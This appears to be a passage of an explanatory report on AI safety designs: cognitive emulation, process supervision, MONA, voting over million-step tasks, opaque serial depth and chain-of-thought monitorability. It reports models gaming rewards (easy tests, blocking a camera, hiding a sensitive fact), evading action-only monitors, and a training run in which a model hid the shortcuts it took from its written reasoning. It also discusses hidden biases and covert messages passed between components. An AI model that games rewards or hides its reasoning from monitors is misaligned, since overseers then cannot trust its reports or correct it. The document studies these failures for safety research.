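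Human reasoning is also hard to copy because people do not fully understand it. Chess players can explain some of their moves, but a strong player often sees that a position is good before working out why. That intuition is Magic by Conjecture's definition. A developer could leave it out and get a weaker player, or train a network to supply it, but then the most important judgments would depend on an opaque component. The builders of Cyc had the same difficulty when they tried to write down common sense.

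It is also unclear where the range of human abilities ends. People became much better at arithmetic once they had a good way of writing numbers, without any change to their brains. A CoEm with human reasoning and better notation might also gain abilities that nobody expected.

Copying a system or speeding it up could take it out of that range even if every step stayed within it. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 years of human thinking in one year. Rules made for people would be inadequate for such a workforce. Conjecture intended to limit this, and the introduction rules out autonomous agents and swarms. But the limits would depend on whoever ran the system. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, said in an interview about the proposal that making a CoEm superhumanly intelligent would probably be as simple as changing some variables, and that the safety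 argument would then fail. Conjecture also acknowledged that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a CoEm.

### A slower path with no published method

Conjecture acknowledged that this was a slower way to reach AGI. It compared its approach to Deep Blue and the faster path to the far stronger AlphaZero, and so conceded much of Sutton's point about building in human knowledge. Conjecture accepted these drawbacks because it considered the faster path intrinsically dangerous, and it said in the introduction that its systems would not be as powerful as a superintelligence.

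Some readers thought this made the plan hopeless. They argued that a CoEm would be harder to build than an ordinary AGI, that it resembled what researchers had attempted before deep learning, and that Conjecture should have started years earlier. A more sympathetic reader pointed out that a rival project to sequence the human genome started about seven years after the original, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. A few readers valued the proposal for being so different from what everyone else was doing.

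The most common complaint was that Conjecture had not said how to build a CoEm. One reader called the post a wish rather than a research agenda. Another guessed that Conjecture planned to study the parts of language models until it could replace them with something it understood, and noted that researchers could explain very little of a large model.

Conjecture said it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. That is a reasonable motive, since a method for building useful human-level systems could also speed up the race. But outsiders could not evaluate the method's safety without those details. The published text describes goals that a safe system might meet but offers little evidence that anyone knew how to meet them.

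### From emulation to software tools

Nearly two years later, Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, set out a five-phase path ending in CoEm. They defined cognitive software as a program for the kind of task that someone could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. In their view, developers should build and test such software as carefully as aircraft control systems.

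Conjecture had released products for the early phases. Its platform, Tactics, let programmers run and publish small AI programs without managing servers. Its programming language, CTAC, mixed ordinary code with requests to a language model, and Leahy and Alfour described it as an early proof of concept. They hoped to add commands that would, for example, record a program's uncertainty at each stage or pause it until a person had checked its recent steps.

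These tools could make an AI program easier to inspect, but the program still had an opaque neural network at its core. In the roadmap's example, one line of code prompts a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. Anyone can read the prompt, but the answer comes from a network that another company may have trained end to end.

In the middle phases, a system would learn by writing readable code, as Voyager does in Minecraft. Leahy and Alfour admired Voyager but noticed that its library became untidy. It began with sensible skills, such as crafting a chest, but later contained a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A library with thousands of near-duplicates would be hard to understand as a whole. The roadmap proposed controlling this with measures of complexity, better debugging tools and human review.

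The most ambitious suggestion was an "empty language model", which would learn general patterns but no facts. Developers would then teach it one fact at a time, check what it had inferred from each, and undo any lesson with unwanted effects. For example, a model that helped programmers would not have to learn human psychology from the comments in their code, which could make it harder for the model to manipulate people. The approach would be less useful against a wrong objective, because a habit such as always going right is a pattern that the empty model could already have learned. Leahy and Alfour said that training an empty model was too expensive for Conjecture, so the company was working on ways to teach existing models more predictably.

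They reported significant progress on that research and a fair amount of earlier work on CoEm, but gave no measurements. One milestone for CoEm would be to capture the techniques that mathematicians use to find proofs and mostly pass on by word of mouth. The roadmap deferred explaining what human cognition is and how to emulate it.

### The end of the company

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The roadmap had assumed that the world would choose not to rush towards superintelligence. Otherwise, a company that deliberately built slower and more limited systems would have to compete with companies that did not.

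Conjecture's closure is weak evidence against CoEm. Start-ups close when they run out of money or customers, and founders sometimes decide they can do more good elsewhere. The closure would count strongly against CoEm only if the company had built one and found it unsafe or useless, but its published plans describe no finished CoEm that anyone could have tested. The safety claims therefore have no experimental support either.

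Other developers could adopt parts of the idea whatever happens to Conjecture. An insurer, for example, can write a workflow in readable steps and record which steps depend on an opaque model. Keeping the whole system within human limits is much harder, because someone must first make the judgments inside those steps understandable. Ought's experiment suggests that smaller steps will not always be enough, since the evidence that the activists were adults was spread across the entire review.

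## Limiting learned components to short reasoning steps

Keeping each reasoning step short may be enough to limit what a model can do out of sight, even if the steps are not human-like. To pursue a goal of its own through a long task, a system has to notice opportunities, work out how to use them and remember what it decided. If each learned component can do only a little computation before it must pass on readable text, most of that work would have to appear in the text, where a person or a program could find it.

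The argument applies only to goals that need planning. Short steps would not remove a steady preference, such as a purchasing agent's bias towards one supplier. The argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well the written reasoning reflects what the model does, both of which researchers can measure.

### Judging the steps

Ought, which ran the film-review experiment, argued for short, supervised steps in 2022. It placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one extreme, developers train the system end to end and judge only the final result. At the other, people divide the task into steps they understand and judge the reasoning in each step. Researchers call this second approach process supervision. Factored cognition is one way to choose the steps.

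Ought's short-term argument for this approach was that it would make systems more useful. Developers cannot train a system on the accuracy of its forecast of a country's electricity demand in 2050, because nobody can score the forecast until then. But a reviewer can check today whether the forecast uses the right population figures and whether each conclusion follows from the last. Ought made the same argument about policy decisions and theoretical research.

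It argued that rewarding a system for sound steps is safer in the long term than rewarding it for the final result, because the system then has less to gain from specification gaming.

One reader replied that human supervision is scarce, and that it might be better used to specify the outcome than to design a complicated process. That seems right where a computer can check the outcome easily and completely, as with a proof in Lean. Process supervision is more useful where the outcome arrives late or is easy to fake. One weakness is that reviewers can reward only the steps that look good to them.

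### Approval instead of later reward

Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, including rewards that arrive many steps later. This lets a system learn long strategies, some of which exploit flaws in the reward in ways that no single step reveals. *MONA* (2025) proposes removing that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If r is the reward at each step and A is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, the two methods train the action at step t to maximize

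$$\underbrace{r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T}_{\text{ordinary reinforcement learning}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{r_t + A_t}_{\text{MONA}}$$

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. The program passes strict tests 60% of the time and easy tests 95% of the time. Ordinary training gives the first step credit for the later reward, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the only reward for the first step is the overseer's approval, which might be 0.8 for strict tests and 0.3 for easy ones, so the model learns to write strict tests.

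The overseer can look as far ahead as they like and, for example, approve of strict tests because these will lead to better software. The model can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Approval must not depend on how things turned out, because training would then reward successful long-term strategies again.

The researchers tried MONA in three environments. One was a two-step coding task like the example above. In another, a language model handled loan applications and could gain reward by hiding a sensitive fact about the applicant in text that was supposed to leave it out. The third was a simple grid world in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera and could earn extra reward by blocking the camera. Ordinary reinforcement learning found the exploit in each case, while MONA avoided it without requiring the overseer to recognize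 it.

MONA's agents gave up some measured reward, but in these environments the extra reward came from cheating. The results are therefore little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose in tasks where an unexpected long-range strategy is legitimate and better. That loss could be large. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. If AlphaGo had been trained on the commentators' immediate approval instead of the later reward for winning, it would have learned not to play that move.

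A model can still fool the overseer within a single step, for example with tests that look strict but aren't. *MONA* accepts this, arguing that flaws within one step are easier to fix than flaws spread over many. The method also removes only the incentive that its own training would have created. It gives a model no new reason to pursue a long-range goal acquired in earlier training, but doesn't necessarily remove that goal.

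### A million moves without an error

Dividing a job into very short steps lets small errors add up, as they do in a long plan based on an imperfect world model. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) overcame this problem with a system called MAKER, in which language models vote on every step.

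The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER prompts a model for one move at a time and samples answers until one has appeared k more times than any other.

A short argument gives the chance that voting picks the right move. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones than the original, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, which gives

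$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p at 0.99, the right answer beats the wrong one by odds of 99 to 1 when k is 1, and by 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, when k is 3. Over the whole puzzle, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 107 | practically zero |
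| 3 | about 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 0.01 | 99% |

In most steps, the first k votes agree and voting ends there, so raising k from 3 to 4 adds only about a third more votes. In the actual run, most steps finished after three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption when copies of one model cast all the votes. Suppose some positions confuse the model, so that each copy picks the right move only 10% of the time. Voting then picks the right move about 0.14% of the time when k is 3 and 0.015% when k is 4, so more voting makes an error more likely. In the real run, a few steps needed many more rounds than the rest, which the researchers recognized as a possible concern. They reduced the problem by discarding answers with warning signs.

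A goal shared by all the copies would break the assumption in the same way. Without communicating, they would all give the same wrong answer at the same steps, and voting can't correct an error that most of the copies make. If this happened at one step in 100,000, the model's accuracy in ordinary tests would hardly change, but the vote would select the wrong answer each time.

The puzzle also suited the method because people already knew how to divide it into steps. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A model therefore needs to know only the current position and the previous move, and a few lines of ordinary code could solve the whole puzzle without a model. The experiment is good evidence that language models can carry out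 a very long procedure reliably, but not that they or anyone else can find such a procedure for running a company or designing a drug.

### Measuring unseen computation

Even a single reasoning step may involve a lot of hidden computation. Before answering, a language model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, one token at a time. Between tokens, it computes with numbers that people cannot easily read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a way to measure how long this hidden computation can be.

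Their measure counts only operations that have to happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer can add all the pairs at the same time, then pair up the results and repeat, finishing in ten rounds, so the calculation has a depth of 10. Depth seems the better measure for planning, because each part of a plan tends to depend on earlier parts. Complexity theorists also have reasons to think that shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, however many operations they do in parallel.

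For a function f, such as the one a network computes, the definition is

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P\ \text{in}\ C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes f, and P is a path through it from input to output. The limit on size excludes a gigantic table that simply lists the answer to every possible input. The opaque serial depth of a system is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

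Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on its depth. A small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a threshold, which takes 2 operations in sequence. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a threshold, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, so the limit is 9. The same method gives limits of 4,490 for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest.

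For the largest model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20. A standard language model can reason for much longer than this only by writing tokens and reading them back. Other designs remove that restriction:

| Design | What passes on without readable text | Approximate growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
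| Standard transformer | Nothing beyond the work on one token | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state, from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | "Thoughts" in the form of numbers | L × N (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Anything that earlier runs stored | No fixed limit |

L is the number of layers, D is the size of the model's internal representation of a token, and N is the number of unreadable thoughts. If a model with a depth of 10,000 had 1,000 such thoughts in a row, its total depth would be about 10 million.

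A model's calculated reasoning depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 rounds. If people can read the intermediate drafts, the model's depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they cannot, its depth could be roughly 48 times that of a single round, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

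To make such judgments before training begins, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose stricter rules. A point in the computation counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Developers must not then add new symbols without human meanings, or train the model to use the old ones as a code for its internal states. For a standard transformer, the resulting depth is roughly

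$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a D of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, that is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but making D 16 times as large raises it by only 20%. This helps explain why depth has grown slowly while models have grown enormously. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

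These rules make the measure easy to apply, but they leave out some real problems. For example, a model's measured depth stays the same if its written reasoning turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to report depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

### Models are doing more in each step

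Direct tests show that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) includes a test that rates mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

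The cause is uncertain. Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think the model could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier ones.

Extra depth is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning also improves as models get better at predicting text. This ability is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the same link.

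This weakens the case for relying on a fixed depth limit. Given ten seconds for a move, a chess master sees much more than a beginner. Similarly, a better-trained model can do more with the same number of sequential operations, so a step that was too short for planning in one model may be long enough in its successor. Because pretraining mainly optimizes for lower perplexity, developers cannot easily avoid this without giving up capability.

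The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much unseen computation it did. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran the Ouro family of looped models with different numbers of loops. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount even when extra loops gave them more computation.

### When training shapes the text

The argument also depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reaches its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning but warned that its usefulness for monitoring might be fragile. Early measurements were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and that monitoring their reasoning worked better than monitoring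 their actions alone. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, and got worse the longer they reasoned.

By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. AISI reported that newer models are better at leaving out particular content on request, although they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. They also more often avoided detection by a monitor that could see only their actions. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than expected.

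These tests mostly show what models can do when asked. Google found that training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

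Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run and 1,260 at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and 801 at the end. A monitor that read only the reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by about a tenth, when they had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

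The result raises a concern about process supervision, which also rewards text for looking right. How serious the concern is depends largely on whether the system needs the text to do its task. Google's model could stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, because the same model wrote the reasoning and the solution. But if one component passes its text to another that receives nothing else, leaving out a necessary part of the work will spoil the second component's output. Developers who want to judge the steps therefore have good reason to pass only the text from one step to the next, and not to score any other reasoning within a step.

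Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not reveal everything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. A correct calculation may show the steps without explaining why the model gave that answer. For example, a purchasing model could write out a sound comparison of prices and delivery times but have chosen which suppliers to compare because it favours one of them.

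Training can also make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it tells a reader about the model's output. If Z is the reasoning and Y is the output, the quantity is

$$I(Z; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The method does not train the model against a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to learn to fool one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. They had degraded these models deliberately, however, and nobody yet knows whether the method would offset the effects of better pretraining in the largest models.

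### Bounding a goal or dividing it

Short steps limit a hidden goal most reliably when each step has one right answer that ordinary code can check. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a program could compare every move with the known rule, leaving a component no choices through which to pursue a hidden goal. Few valuable tasks have steps like this, and those that do may not need a language model.

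Short reasoning steps can also help by limiting the information each component receives. Suppose an AI system values a company in 20 steps, each of which multiplies a running estimate by a factor such as expected sales growth. If the models favour a particular company, ordinary code can remove its name before each step. A component that sees only a few figures, and can return only a number, may then be unable to tell which estimates to raise. It also has little room to pass a message to the next component. Both protections weaken if the components exchange paragraphs of text, because a description of the business may identify it, and the choice of wording can carry a message that a reviewer would not notice.

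But suppose the models simply prefer high valuations. If each one chooses a factor 2% too high, the final estimate is too high by

$$1.02^{20} - 1 \approx 49\%$$

A reviewer checking each step would probably accept an error of 2%. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error in the final estimate would be about 9%. They don't cancel when the components share a preference, because it pushes the errors in the same direction. No component made a plan, and the bias remained after the job was divided, but each step's share was too small for anyone to object to.

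Developers could detect this bias by comparing finished valuations with the prices at which companies later sold. That means judging outcomes again, but developers could use the prices only to test the models, not to reward them, so that training wouldn't teach the models to manipulate the prices. Giving different steps to models from different AI companies might also help, as it does with critics.

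This approach also needs a way to choose the steps. MAKER could use a known procedure, but for unfamiliar jobs a general model would probably choose them, as in other modular designs. If that model is planning a company valuation and leaves out a step to check the company's debts, the valuation will be wrong even if every other component does its work perfectly. People who read the list of steps may notice the omission, but only if they know the subject well enough to have made a similar list themselves.
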